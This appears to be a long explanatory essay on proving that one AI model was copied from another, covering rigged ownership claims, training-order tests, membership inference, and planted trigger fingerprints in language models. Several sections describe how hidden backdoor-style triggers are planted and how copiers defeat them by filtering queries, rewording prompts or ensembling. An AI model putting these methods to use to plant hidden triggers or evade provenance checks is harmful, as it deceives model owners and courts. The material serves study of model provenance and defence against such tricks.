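Whoever picks the questions can partly control which models match. A company that wants to harass a competitor could pick questions that produce a match with a model it knows to be independent.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, showed how to do this with image classifiers, which assign a label to a picture. In a typical ownership test for such models, the owner registers some pictures with odd, incorrect labels. The source model gives those labels, and so should its copies, while independent models should not. The cheat relies on adversarial examples, pictures with slight alterations that lead a classifier to a wrong label. An adversarial example made for one classifier often fools others too. An honest owner tries to find pictures that fool only their own model and its descendants. A dishonest one looks for pictures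 that fool everybody:

1. Train a source model, and a few separate helper models for the same task.
2. Alter each picture to increase the errors of all these models together. In the simplest version, the accuser maximises L(F(x), y) + (1/n) Σ L(Fᵢ(x), y), where F is the source model, F₁ to Fₙ are the helpers, x is the altered picture and y its true label. The loss L grows as a model becomes less confident in the true label.
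3. Register the source model, the pictures and the wrong labels with a trusted timestamp.
4. Wait until a competitor releases a model for the same task, then demand a test.

The accuser finishes step 3 before the competitor's model exists, so the registered evidence looks perfectly proper.

Liu and colleagues tried this against six published ownership tests, using 100 pictures each time. For five of the tests, the score is the share of pictures that get the registered label. Liu and colleagues considered several thresholds for the judge to use. The strictest was the lowest score among copies that the judge had made of a source model, and a middle one averaged the scores of copies and independent models. On two standard picture collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, independent models exceeded the middle threshold in every test and usually exceeded the strictest one. One CIFAR-10 model with a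 different architecture and different training pictures gave the registered wrong label 94% of the time in three of the tests.

They also made a false claim against Rekognition, Amazon's commercial service for analysing faces, without knowing its architecture or training data. They trained a source model and two helpers on a public collection of celebrity photographs. Rekognition gave the registered wrong answers for 68% of the altered pictures. This exceeded the strictest threshold for each of the five tests, which ranged from 2% to 59%, so a judge would have ruled against Amazon every time. The sixth test measures signs that a suspect model learned from the owner's training pictures. Rekognition scored 0 out of 100 when the test was run honestly and 99.9 when it was run with doctored pictures.

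The attack takes little computation once the models are trained. Preparing the pictures took about ten minutes on one graphics processor. The accuser's model can be less accurate than the competitor's. On CIFAR-10, an accuser could use a source model with 75% accuracy to claim one with 86%. But the accuser needs data similar to the competitor's, which may protect models trained on rare or private data.

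Accusers can also cheat by using inputs that models answer correctly. In *FIT-Print*, Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied tests that compare how two models' outputs vary across a set of pictures. They altered the pictures so that any competent model would classify them correctly and with high confidence. In one test on photographs of dogs, this reduced the average distance between the source model and independent models from 0.131 to 0.093. Models that really were derived from the source had an average distance of 0.108, so the independent models now appeared closer to the source, on average, than the derived ones.

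Nobody seems to have carried out the full attack, with claims registered in advance, against large language models, but parts of it already work. HuRef multiplies a model's weight matrices to produce a fingerprint, and in one version the result also depends on chosen input tokens. *SELF* (2025) attacks that version with tokens that make the fingerprint of Qwen1.5-7B closely resemble that of the unrelated Llama 2 7B, without changing either model. Access to the weights therefore doesn't prevent a false match if the accuser chooses the inputs. A dishonest owner could also keep strengthening TCF's nonsense prefixes until they also sway unrelated models.

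### Defences against false claims

A timestamped commitment is the simplest defence. The owner publishes a cryptographic digest of the model, the test inputs and the expected answers, with a date that others can verify. Others can then detect any later change. This stops an accuser from querying a competitor's model and then writing a test to fit it. It also settles disputes in which both sides claim the same model, since the claim with the earlier date wins. It doesn't stop an accuser who prepared rigged inputs in advance. In 2023 Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with such a timestamp.

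The accused developer can also train its model to resist adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, this cut the share of matching pictures from 94% to 32.5%, but it also lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%, and such training takes 3 to 30 times as long. A share of 32.5% would still exceed 29%, the middle threshold for one of the tests. It also seems unfair to make innocent developers accept lower accuracy and longer training to protect themselves against false accusations.

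FIT-Print restricts what the accuser can register. The owner first chooses a target pattern, such as a logo of 16 by 16 black and white squares, which amounts to 256 bits. The owner then alters a set of pictures until the source model's outputs spell out the logo. In one version, the bit for picture x with alteration r is

bit = sign( cos(M(x + r), M(x)) − cos(π/8) )

where M(x) is the model's list of output values and the first cosine measures how similar the two lists are. The bit is positive if the alteration barely changes the output and negative if it changes it a lot. A verifier runs the same pictures through the suspect and counts the wrong bits. A model that produced bits at random would get about 128 of the 256 wrong. The limit is 80, because the probability that random bits would do that well is less than one in a billion.

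In Shao and colleagues' experiments, FIT-Print recognised all 48 reused models and wrongly flagged none in 144 comparisons with independent models. Five older black-box methods wrongly flagged between 4% and 40% of the same comparisons. Shao and colleagues also tested whether a dishonest accuser could cheat by tuning the pictures on independent models as well as their own, but this did not bring other independent models under the limit.

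Shao and colleagues have no proof that a better attack would fail. The one-in-a-billion figure applies to random pictures, which a cheat does not use. They argue that it is harder to push many models towards one chosen output than towards any wrong output. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, however, pictures aimed at a chosen wrong label fooled an independent ImageNet model 88% of the time, compared with 73% for pictures aimed at any wrong label. A 256-bit pattern is much harder to hit than a label, so the argument may still hold for FIT-Print. The margin also shrinks when the verifier sees only the suspect's top answer. Independent models then got 37% to 40% of the bits wrong on average, not far above the limit of 31.6%. For text, Shao and colleagues offer only a small trial on two early language models, GPT-2 and BERT, and give no false-alarm rate for independent models. The scheme also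 needs a trusted registry, which does not exist yet, though they suggest that patent offices or AI regulators could run one.

The remaining option is to let a neutral party choose the questions. For fingerprints this is fairly easy, since the owner can commit to the model alone and a court's expert can generate the questions if a dispute arises. For marks planted during training, the expert would have to supply the questions before every release, although few releases lead to a dispute. An expert can also check an owner's own questions by trying them on several independent models. If those models match as well, the questions are rigged or useless. An accuser who managed to query the expert's models could design questions to pass this check, so Liu and colleagues recommend limiting the number of disputes anyone may bring, or charging for them. Neutral questions remove the accuser's influence,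 but they can't remove a real resemblance between models. The two Pythia models would probably agree unusually often whoever chose the questions.

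## Can the order of the training data identify a model's descendants?

EleutherAI trained its two Pythia 1.4B models on nearly the same text, so they give similar answers, but it shuffled the text differently for each. Kuditipudi and colleagues use the training order to distinguish a model's descendants from independent models that behave similarly. A language model memorizes text from late in its training slightly better than text from early on, and a fine-tuned copy inherits this pattern. An independent model can match the pattern only by chance.

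### Why later text leaves a stronger trace

Developers usually shuffle their training data and feed it to the model in batches. Training on each batch makes the model slightly more likely to produce that batch's text, and training on later batches partly undoes this effect. Kuditipudi and colleagues compare the result to a palimpsest, a parchment on which older writing still shows faintly beneath the new.

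*The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts, 2026) reports an experiment with OLMo 2 7B, a model whose developers published its training data. Potts's colleague Jing Huang inserted one new passage into further training and tracked the model's loss on it. The loss is the average negative log-likelihood per token, so a lower loss means that the model assigns the passage a higher probability. The loss fell from about 2.74 to 2.48 within 25 steps, then rose slowly to between 2.50 and 2.55 by step 200, so most of the memory remained.

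Earlier evidence had pointed the other way. Pythia's developers found that the passages their models could recite word for word were spread evenly over the training run. Potts suspects that this yes-or-no measure hid the effect, since a passage can become more probable without the model being able to recite it. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports a related effect in a model that had learned two sets of aliases one after the other. After some extra training to tell the sets apart, the model identified an alias's set correctly 79.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

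### Why the p-value is exact

When a developer shuffles its training data, every order is equally likely. If a suspect model is independent of that training run, the correlation between its behaviour and the true order should therefore rank at random among the correlations that other orders would give. The permutation test on weights uses the same argument, with random starting weights in place of the shuffled data.

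To test whether the order of the training data identifies a model's descendants, the investigator can generate as many alternative orders as needed on a computer. The p-value is exact whatever data the two developers used, because the test only requires that the training order was shuffled at random. Similarity scores lack this guarantee because they depend on the choice of control models. Some permutation tests also lack it. For example, Qiu and colleagues permute the distances between a suspect model and its candidate parents, so their p-value depends on assumptions about those distances and about how the investigator drew the prompts.

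The independent twin of Pythia 1.4B had higher next-token agreement with that model than one real fine-tune did. A test against the order of Pythia 1.4B's training data distinguished the two, with a p-value of 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ for the fine-tune and 0.96 for the twin.

The test also gives evidence of which model descends from the other, which a comparison of weights usually doesn't. A random shuffle cannot have influenced a model that already existed. If the source descended from the suspect, or both descended from a third model, the suspect would show no trace of the source's own shuffle.

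But a low p-value shows a link to the training order, and two models can share an order without sharing weights. The Pythia models of different sizes were trained in the same order, so a descendant of any one of them will match the order used for all. *SwaFlow* (2026), another suite of open models, comes with code that rebuilds its training order from a seed. Anyone could train a new model from random weights in that order, and the test would link it to *SwaFlow*. If the order is unpublished, such a match is hardly possible by accident.

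### The query test

The owner draws a random sample of n passages from the training data and notes each passage's position tᵢ in the source model's training order. The owner then computes the log-likelihood of each passage under the suspect model. If the suspect descends from the source, passages that came later in training should be slightly more probable.

Most of the variation between passages has nothing to do with memory, because a nursery rhyme is easier to predict than a table of chemical data. A reference model removes much of this noise. Suppose the suspect gives the rhyme a log-likelihood of −40 and the table −210, while the reference gives them −41 and −209. Subtracting leaves +1 and −1, which are much easier to compare. The test statistic is Spearman's rank correlation between these differences and the positions:

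r = Spearman(log p_suspect(xᵢ) − log p_reference(xᵢ), tᵢ)

To turn r into a p-value, the investigator calculates

t = r √((n − 2) / (1 − r²))

and looks it up in a t-distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. The correlations that Kuditipudi and colleagues found were mostly between 0.001 and 0.1. Take a correlation of 0.01. Over 10,000 passages t is about 1, and chance alone would produce a value that high 16% of the time. Over a million passages t is about 10, and the probability drops below 10⁻²³. A correlation ten times weaker needs a hundred times as many passages.

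The p-value is valid with any reference model that is independent of the source's training run, but a poor reference makes the test much less sensitive. In one trial, Kuditipudi and colleagues tested the deduplicated Pythia 6.9B on 20 million tokens of its own training data. The p-value was 0.21 without a reference and 0.008 with Llama 3 8B as the reference. It was 8 × 10⁻²⁰ with the version of Pythia 6.9B that EleutherAI had trained on the full version of the same data, but few companies have such a closely matched model.

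### Results on Pythia and OLMo

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 derived models, 29 from the Pythia family and 12 from the OLMo family. For 34 of them, the p-value was at most 10⁻⁸. The paper's abstract mentions six exceptions, but its tables contain seven. They also tested six models against the two Pythia orders that had not trained on either order, including Llama 3 8B and a Pythia model with a different seed, and every p-value was above 0.1.

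The three OLMo exceptions had p-values between 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁵, still low enough for most purposes. The four Pythia exceptions were all small, with 1.4 billion parameters, and for three of them the test found little or nothing, with p-values from 0.03 to 0.64. Those three had also become much worse at predicting ordinary text. Their loss on the original training data had risen from about 3 to between 4.5 and 5.6, so the probability of a typical token had dropped from 5% to about 1% or less. Kuditipudi and colleagues conclude that a copier can evade the test only by degrading the model. That may be too optimistic, because one of the three is a finance model, to judge by its name, and a model can get worse at predicting web pages while getting better at the job its developer wants it to do.

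The trace remains detectable after much more training if the model is large enough. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested whether they could still detect the order of Pythia 6.9B's first 70,000 training steps after 70,000 more. With 40,000 passages, the p-value was about 2 × 10⁻⁶⁶. Smaller Pythia models gave weaker results. For one version of OLMo 7B, a trace of the first pass through the data remained after another 2.3 trillion tokens of training, but finding it took 256 million tokens of queries, and the p-value was just below 10⁻⁴.

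The test also exposed an apparent labelling mistake. The table gives p-values for some Pythia models against the training-data orders of both the full Pile and its deduplicated version.

| Model, as labelled | Order of the full Pile | Order of the deduplicated Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 5.1 × 10⁻⁶² | 0.35 |
| Pythia 2.8B deduplicated, early version | 0.73 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷⁹ |
| **Pythia 2.8B deduplicated** | **1.2 × 10⁻⁶⁰** | **0.91** |
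| Pythia 12B deduplicated | 0.93 | 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁵⁸ |

The model in bold matches the wrong data order. Kuditipudi and colleagues infer that EleutherAI trained it on the full Pile, contrary to its documentation. The discrepancy matters because researchers often use this model to study how training works. The order can't show whether the file is a copy of the ordinary Pythia 2.8B or the product of a separate run, but anyone could find out by comparing the two models' public weights.

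### When the API returns only text

When a service doesn't reveal the probability of a supplied text, the investigator can estimate it by sending the start of a training passage and checking whether the model continues with the true next token. Kuditipudi and colleagues did this with three million passages and OLMo 7B. With one attempt per passage, each estimate is either 0 or 1, but the resulting ranking of the passages had a correlation of 0.71 with the true ranking, and the p-value was 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. Four attempts per passage lowered the p-value to 5.6 × 10⁻⁷, and sixteen attempts did no better, with a p-value of 6.4 × 10⁻⁶.

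This trial used the source model itself, which is the easiest case. Chat models would be harder because they often don't continue a fragment of text.

Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that a full test through an API would cost about $179 at the May 2025 prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, which is cheap for evidence in a dispute. But the test would send seven requests for each of eight million passages, and a provider that receives 56 million requests for fragments of web text might well notice and block them.

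### Testing text found in the wild

Kuditipudi and colleagues also offer two tests for an investigator who has only found text and cannot query the model.

One method relies on a model's tendency to repeat phrases from its training data, especially recent data. The owner counts how many runs of up to eight tokens the found text shares with each training batch. If the text came from the source or a descendant, later batches should match more often. This requires no new training, but it does require a searchable index of the training data. An index of less than a fifth of Pythia's data filled 258 gigabytes.

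Kuditipudi and colleagues say that this test needs several hundred thousand tokens, but their detailed results suggest that it needs more. For text from an unaltered Pythia model, the median p-value was 0.30 with 640,000 tokens and 0.025 with 1.28 million, about as much text as ten novels. After the model had trained for another tenth of its original run, the median was still 0.044 with 19.2 million tokens. A single social-media account would have too little text for this test, but the researchers suggest that it could help estimate how much of a platform's text comes from one model.

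The other test needs much less text but more computing. The owner goes back to a saved copy of the source from near the end of training, reshuffles the remaining data, and trains several alternative versions of the finished model. Text from the source should be more probable under the original than under the alternatives. The score is

z = (log-likelihood under the original − average under the alternatives) / standard deviation of the alternatives

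Kuditipudi and colleagues tested this mostly on small models with three million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. Repeating the last 2% of training was enough to get p-values below 0.001 from 320 tokens of text. The test lost its power once a copier fine-tuned the model on about 1% as many documents as it was originally trained on.

The tests on larger models used OLMo 2, whose developers had already trained three versions of the final stage on different shuffles of the data. With 640 tokens, the median p-value was 0.006 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.0014 for the 7-billion-parameter one. These p-values are too low because the calculation assumes that z is normally distributed, although the standard deviation comes from only two alternative models. A t-distribution, which allows for this, would raise 0.0014 to about 0.12, and ranking three models cannot give a p-value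 below one in three. So far, the evidence that a few hundred tokens are enough comes from the toy models.

### Dataset inference

An older method, dataset inference, also uses the owner's knowledge of the training data, but it compares that data with data the source model wasn't trained on. Maini, Yaghini and Papernot developed it for image classifiers in *Dataset Inference* (2021). A classifier tends to be more confident about pictures it was trained on, and a stolen copy inherits some of this confidence. Without access to the weights, the owner can measure this confidence by adding more and more random noise to a picture until the suspect model labels it differently. The owner then tests whether this takes more noise for private training pictures than for unseen ones.

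With ten private CIFAR-10 images, the p-value was around 10⁻²⁷ for a fine-tuned copy, 10⁻⁴ for a model that had learned only from the source model's answers, and 0.675 for an independent model. Detecting a model that learned only from answers is an advantage, because all the derived models in the Pythia and OLMo tests had inherited weights.

However, the method depends on secrecy. Kuditipudi and colleagues point out that a copier who obtains the unseen examples can also train on them, which removes the difference. Each test also reveals some of the private data to the other side.

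More seriously, dataset inference can flag an innocent developer's model as stolen. Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, split the CIFAR-10 training pictures into two halves and trained one model on each. The test wrongly classified the second model as stolen from the first, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁸. Revealing more pictures made the false result look stronger. Maini and colleagues had missed this because their independent model had trained on the same pictures that the test used as examples of unseen data. Szyller and colleagues also trained a model on stolen data in a way that makes it resistant to noise. This training lowered the model's accuracy from 92% to 86%, but the test failed to flag the model (p = 0.15).

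*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) adapted the idea to language models, to help writers find out whether a developer had trained on their books. A neutral arbiter compares the suspect model's token probabilities on the published text with those on similar unpublished text. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) notes that writers seldom keep suitable unpublished text, and proposes generating some by machine. The arbiter then has to correct for any subtle differences between the generated text and the writer's own.

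### Membership inference as evidence

Membership inference tests whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Most methods check whether the model assigns the text an unusually high probability. Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations*, recount that early successes with language models were largely illusory. Researchers had compared older texts from the training data with newer texts outside it, and the methods were detecting differences between the periods. On properly matched texts, the methods did no better than guessing.

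Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that better methods won't solve the problem. Finding the false-positive rate would require retraining the model without the disputed text, which outsiders can't do. Comparing a published text with unpublished alternatives doesn't work either. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could as easily have chosen Leo Osborne. A model that wasn't trained on her books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because the web is full of reviews and fan pages about him.

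They do accept a test based on a random choice made in advance. For example, a newspaper could attach a random nine-digit number to each article, then check how highly the model ranks the true number among all the possible ones. If the number influenced nothing else in the training data, a model that wasn't trained on the article has at most a k/N chance of ranking it in the top k of N possible numbers. The training-order tests apply the same principle to the random shuffling of training data, which most developers do anyway.

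In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) imagine a dispute in which the judge can't see the training data and the accused developer may have paraphrased it before training. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on original and on paraphrased texts, then tried nine membership tests. The tests were much less accurate after paraphrasing, even though the texts kept their meaning. Ertan and colleagues conclude that such tests are not sufficient evidence on their own.

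In *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on conversations between doctors and patients. The test wrongly identified ChatGPT's imitations of such conversations as the training data, probably because machine-written text is easier to predict. They propose comparing the style of the whole dataset with that of the model's output.

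A negative result doesn't clear the accused developer either, because the test may have missed the text. Shetty and colleagues therefore designed a separate test to show that a developer did not use a dataset. It checks whether the suspect model ranks the documents by difficulty much as a model that never saw them would.

Two developers can train on the same web pages, so even a perfect membership test would not prove that one model came from another. Two developers working independently are far less likely to train on those pages in the same order.

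### What the owner needs

The training-order tests require a record of the source model's training data and the order in which it was used. Developers who publish everything, such as those behind Pythia and OLMo, can provide this record. Most companies keep their data secret for commercial or copyright reasons, but they can still run the tests privately. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that these companies could convince outsiders by disclosing the order of only some of the documents, such as the Wikipedia articles.

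The other side also has to trust the record. A dishonest accuser could query the suspect first, sort the passages by probability, and present the result as the training order. A timestamped commitment to the order, made before the suspect's release, would prevent this. Generating the order from a seed, as in *SwaFlow*, also makes cheating harder, because the accuser would have to search for a seed that fits. Getting a false p-value of 10⁻¹⁰ that way would take about ten billion attempts.

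The largest models in these experiments had 12 billion parameters, and nobody seems to have published a test on a model many times that size. Larger Pythia models showed a stronger trace, which is encouraging, but the test required far more queries for OLMo models, which were trained on far more text. The fine-tunes were ordinary public models whose makers had no reason to hide their origin.

An owner without a training record has to accept weaker evidence. In *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?*, Kim and Lee tried to recognise descendants from a single log-probability per token, without choosing the prompts. Across 182 model variants, their score reached an AUC of 0.85 to 1.00, even when the test was made harder by using unrelated models from the same family. They recommend the score for screening, not for definitive attribution.

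## Can a developer mark a model so that copies can be recognised?

A shuffled training order is good evidence because an independent model could match it only by luck. A developer can get the same advantage by planting a random feature in a model before release and looking for it later in suspect models. Researchers call this feature a watermark, a backdoor or a fingerprint. According to Xu and colleagues, "fingerprint" used to mean only features that nobody had planted, but now covers both kinds.

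In 2017 Uchida and colleagues trained image-recognition networks so that a secret calculation on some of a network's weights produced a chosen string of bits. The owner needed access to the weights to read this mark. In 2018 Adi and colleagues put the mark into the model's behaviour instead, by training an image classifier to give fixed wrong labels to a secret set of pictures. The owner could then check a suspected copy by sending it those pictures.

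### Secret triggers in language models

*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same idea to text. The developer makes ten triggers by scrambling classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens, and adds the word "FINGERPRINT" to each. The developer then fine-tunes the model to answer all ten with the Japanese word for hedgehog. The training data also includes 50 ordinary instructions, which keep the model from answering everything with nonsense. Fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter model this way takes under a minute on one graphics processor.

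How well the mark lasts depends on how the developer plants it. In ten of the 11 models tested, when the training that planted the mark changed all the weights, only 32% to 44% of the triggers still worked after ordinary fine-tuning. Wording the triggers as a conversation and training the model only on the answers raised this to 100% in 11 of 12 tests. Another version keeps part of the mark in a small add-on network that the developer never publishes. All its triggers survived, but the owner needs some of the suspect model's weights to run the check.

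Scrambled strings are easy to spot, so a company that hosts a stolen model could refuse to answer them. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, use natural-looking text with plausible but unusual answers. For a question about the official language of Germany, the answer might be "Deutsch" instead of "German". The developer chooses each answer in three steps:

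1. List the possible next tokens from most to least likely.
2. Skip the most likely tokens, which together have a probability of about 80%.
3. Pick one of the next three at random.

The model has to change less to learn these answers because they are already fairly plausible. Nasery and colleagues planted 24,576 prompt-and-answer pairs in Llama 3.1 8B without a significant drop in its benchmark scores, whereas earlier schemes managed a few hundred at most. When they planted 1,024 pairs, the model still gave 77% of the answers after fine-tuning on a standard set of instructions.

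### What is a match worth?

Suppose an owner plants eight triggers, and an unrelated model gives the planted answer to each with a probability of one in a thousand. The probability that it matches on three or more is

P = Σ C(8, j) × 0.001ʲ × 0.999⁸⁻ʲ, for j from 3 to 8

where C(8, j) is the number of ways to choose j triggers out of eight. Almost all of the sum comes from j = 3, for which C(8, 3) is 56, and the total is 5.6 × 10⁻⁸, or about 6 in 100 million.

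This is correct only if unrelated models match at a rate of one in a thousand. To support that rate with 95% confidence, an owner would need about 3,000 attempts on unrelated models without a single match. The rate may be higher for natural questions. The answers that Nasery and colleagues chose had an average probability of 1.4% in the model before they marked it. An unrelated model that gave those answers equally often would match on three or more of eight questions about once in 7,000 tests.

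The calculation also assumes that a match on one trigger doesn't make a match on another more likely. This is doubtful when all the triggers have the same answer, because a model that for some reason replies "hedgehog" to one meaningless string may do so to all of them. In the worst case, eight matches are no stronger evidence than one, and the probability rises to one in a thousand.

The owner must fix the triggers, the answers and the threshold before querying the suspect, and must report every trigger they tried. An owner who screens 1,000 models should multiply the probability by 1,000, which still gives only about 1 in 18,000. The calculation does not protect against an accuser who deliberately picks triggers that produce the same answer from many models.

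Nasery and colleagues avoid having to estimate the rate. Since the owner picks each answer at random from k candidates and keeps the choice secret, an independent model has at most a 1/k chance of matching it, however similar its training was. With M pairs, the probability of more than m matches is then at most

exp(−(2/M) × (m − M/k)²)

With 1,024 pairs and three candidates for each, an independent model should match on no more than about 341 pairs on average. A copy that kept 77% of the marks would match on about 788, and the probability that an independent model would match on that many is below 10⁻¹⁶⁰.

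A threshold also has to allow for triggers that stop working. If each of eight triggers has a 40% chance of surviving fine-tuning, independently of the others, a real copy will produce fewer than three matches about 32% of the time.

### Marks spread over a whole topic

Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, do without individual triggers and mark everything the model writes on one topic, or in one language, such as French. They use a known method for marking text. At each step, a secret key and the preceding tokens divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens in a way that looks random, and the software slightly raises the logits of the green ones. Gloaguen and colleagues train the model to imitate this preference in French and to behave as before in everything else. The mark is then in the weights, so it works whatever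 software runs the model. (Another model trained on the French text may pick it up too.)

To check a suspect, the owner asks it many questions in French and counts the green tokens in the answers. If γ is the share of green tokens expected without a mark, γ̂ is the observed share and n is the number of tokens, then, leaving out a small correction,

z = (γ̂ − γ) / √(γ(1 − γ) / n)

Suppose half the tokens would be green without a watermark, and 51% of the suspect model's tokens are green. In one answer of 200 tokens, z is only 0.28, which is consistent with chance. Over 1,000 such answers, z is 8.9, and a value that high would occur by chance with probability about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. Gloaguen and colleagues estimate that 1,000 queries cost about $0.20.

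In *The Shape of Ownership*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead mark the way a model builds its sentences. They train it to end its answers to mathematics problems with a sentence that follows one of several secret patterns of meaning, in whatever words suit the problem. Three marked models did this in 96 to 100 of 100 answers. The owner claims a suspect model if more than 22 of its 100 answers fit. This threshold is meant to keep false positives below one in a thousand, but it assumes that an unmarked model will fit a pattern at most 2.95% of the time, a figure that comes from control models. An independent model with an unusual habit of phrasing could exceed that rate, a problem that doesn't arise with a random key.

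### Keeping part of the secret outside the model

An owner who reveals a trigger in a lawsuit may never be able to use it again. The losing side can share it, and others can train their copies to ignore it. Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *iSeal*, try to solve this by replacing the fixed list of triggers with a secret code:

1. A registration authority draws a random key of 32 hexadecimal digits and uses it to set the weights of a small separate network, the encoder.
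2. The encoder turns ordinary sentences into coded strings, and the developer trains the model to turn these back into the sentences.
3. In a dispute, a judge encodes a sentence, sends the result to the suspect and measures how closely the reply resembles the original sentence. An error-correcting code helps if the suspect's operator has altered the reply.
4. In the next dispute, the judge uses a different sentence.

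There are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible keys, and a key with a single wrong digit did not trigger the mark. After ordinary fine-tuning, the mark still worked every time on the four models for which Xiong and colleagues report results. The coded strings aren't natural language, though, so an operator might recognise and block them. The security proof covers a simplified encoder and a limited number of revealed examples. The scheme also needs an authority and a judge whom both sides trust.

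### An accidental mark: Llama3-V

A model can also carry an unplanned mark that helps people recognise copies. At the end of May 2024, a team that included two Stanford students released Llama3-V, a model that can read images. In a public post to MiniCPM's developers, the Hugging Face user pzc163 pointed out that the new model's code matched that of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 except for formatting and variable names. Llama3-V also had the same tokenizer, including special tokens that the MiniCPM team had just invented. Llama3-V's developers replied that the tokenizer came from an older model, MiniCPM-V 2, but that model's tokenizer file is different.

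Shared code and a shared tokenizer don't prove that anyone copied the weights. Stronger evidence was that Llama3-V, like MiniCPM, could read the Tsinghua bamboo slips, which carry Chinese characters from the Warring States period (475–221 BC). (Zhang and Goldstein recall them as oracle bone inscriptions.) MiniCPM's developers had trained their model to read these characters as an unannounced experiment. According to TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024), they had spent months scanning and labelling the characters and had not published the data.

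The MiniCPM team tested several models based on Llama 3 on 1,000 images of the characters. Llama3-V and MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 gave the same answer for 87% of the images, while no other pair of models agreed on any. Llama3-V got 236 images wrong and MiniCPM got 194 wrong. Both got the same 182 images wrong, compared with about 46 expected if their errors had been unrelated. These figures also imply that the two models gave the same wrong answer to roughly 118 images. Some images are harder than others, which could explain part of the overlap in errors, but difficulty alone is unlikely to produce so many identical wrong answers.

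The team also ran Llama3-V's weights with MiniCPM's code after renaming the parameters. This makes copied weights a better explanation than training on MiniCPM's answers, which would also have required suitable pictures of the characters. The South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model* reports that the two students apologised and admitted that their architecture was "very similar" to MiniCPM's.

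Most owners can't count on a mark like this, since few developers have an unpublished ability to test for.

### Do marks survive changes to the model?

The evidence on whether marks survive fine-tuning is contradictory. Most of it comes from papers that propose a new scheme and retest older ones for comparison. Two such papers, *KinGuard* (2026) and *DNF* (2026), retested Instructional Fingerprinting and Chain & Hash. Chain & Hash uses a cryptographic hash to select the answers to ordinary questions, so that the owner can't choose them freely. The table shows how often marks survived ordinary fine-tuning. Percentages are shares of triggers that still worked, and the other figures count successful checks.

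| Scheme | Its designers' own tests | Tests by designers of other schemes |
|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 32% to 100%, depending on the version | Xiong and colleagues: 100%; *DNF*: 100%; *KinGuard*: unreliable; Gloaguen and colleagues: 15 of 90; Sun and colleagues: 3 of 4 |
| Chain & Hash | not reported here | *KinGuard*: 0%; *DNF*: 0%; Sun and colleagues: 2 of 4 |
| Natural-looking pairs | 77% of 1,024 pairs | Gloaguen and colleagues: 5 of 90; Sun and colleagues: 0 of 4 |
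| Topic-wide watermark | 90 of 90 | Sun and colleagues: 1 of 4 |
| Secret sentence patterns | 4 of 4 | none |

Part of the disagreement comes from different set-ups. Nasery and colleagues tested their natural-looking pairs on a base model, while Gloaguen and colleagues used chat models. The topic-wide watermark may have done badly in the retest because Sun and colleagues built their own version for mathematics instead of French. Gloaguen and colleagues had warned that the method needs a topic on which the model can continue a text in many ways, and a calculation leaves little choice of words. But some conflicts are harder to explain. When an operator reworded the questions before passing them to Qwen2.5-3B, Gloaguen and colleagues still detected Instructional Fingerprinting in all five attempts, but Sun and colleagues did not. Until a neutral group runs the same tests on every scheme, an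 owner should try a mark on their own model before relying on it.

Findings on merging also conflict. *KinGuard* reports that merging quickly erased both Instructional Fingerprinting and Chain & Hash from Llama 2 7B. On Mistral, *DNF* also found that Chain & Hash had largely vanished once two models were mixed equally, but that Instructional Fingerprinting held up much better. The choice of model may explain the difference, since *ImF* (2025) describes the effects of merging as highly unpredictable across architectures. *ForgetMark* (2026) marks a model by making it forget selected facts. Its mark survived merging well but faded under continued fine-tuning, as the model recovered what it had forgotten.

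Pruning can also mean setting the least important weights to zero, which damages triggers when enough of them are zeroed. In tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, Instructional Fingerprinting was still detectable in 22 of 30 attempts with a fifth of the weights at zero, but in none of 30 with half at zero. Quantisation to four bits did not reduce its detection, but cut detection of the natural-looking pairs to 6 of 15 attempts. A short system prompt naming the company that ran the model cut detection to 6 of 15 for Instructional Fingerprinting and 2 of 15 for the natural-looking pairs. The topic-wide watermark passed all of these tests.

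A determined operator is a much bigger problem than ordinary changes. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, assumed an operator who knows how a scheme works but not its secrets, and who wants to keep the model useful to customers. Such an operator could filter suspicious requests or alter answers so that all of the owner's test queries failed for eight of ten published schemes. The failure rate was 94% for another scheme and 65% for a watermark limited to certain topics. Most planted marks are therefore more useful for catching careless copiers than determined ones.

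Combining a copied model with others in an ensemble can also hide a trigger, because the models without the trigger can outvote the copy. *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) studies ensembles of two to four models. The danger is greater when an owner gives every licensee a differently marked copy to trace leaks, because licensees who pool their copies can see where the answers differ. In *Scalable Fingerprinting*, Nasery and colleagues respond by giving each mark to a random 24.3% of the copies. With 2,048 marks in total, each copy carries about 500, and any three copies share about 29 that comparing them cannot reveal. The owner could then nearly always identify at least one of three colluding licensees.

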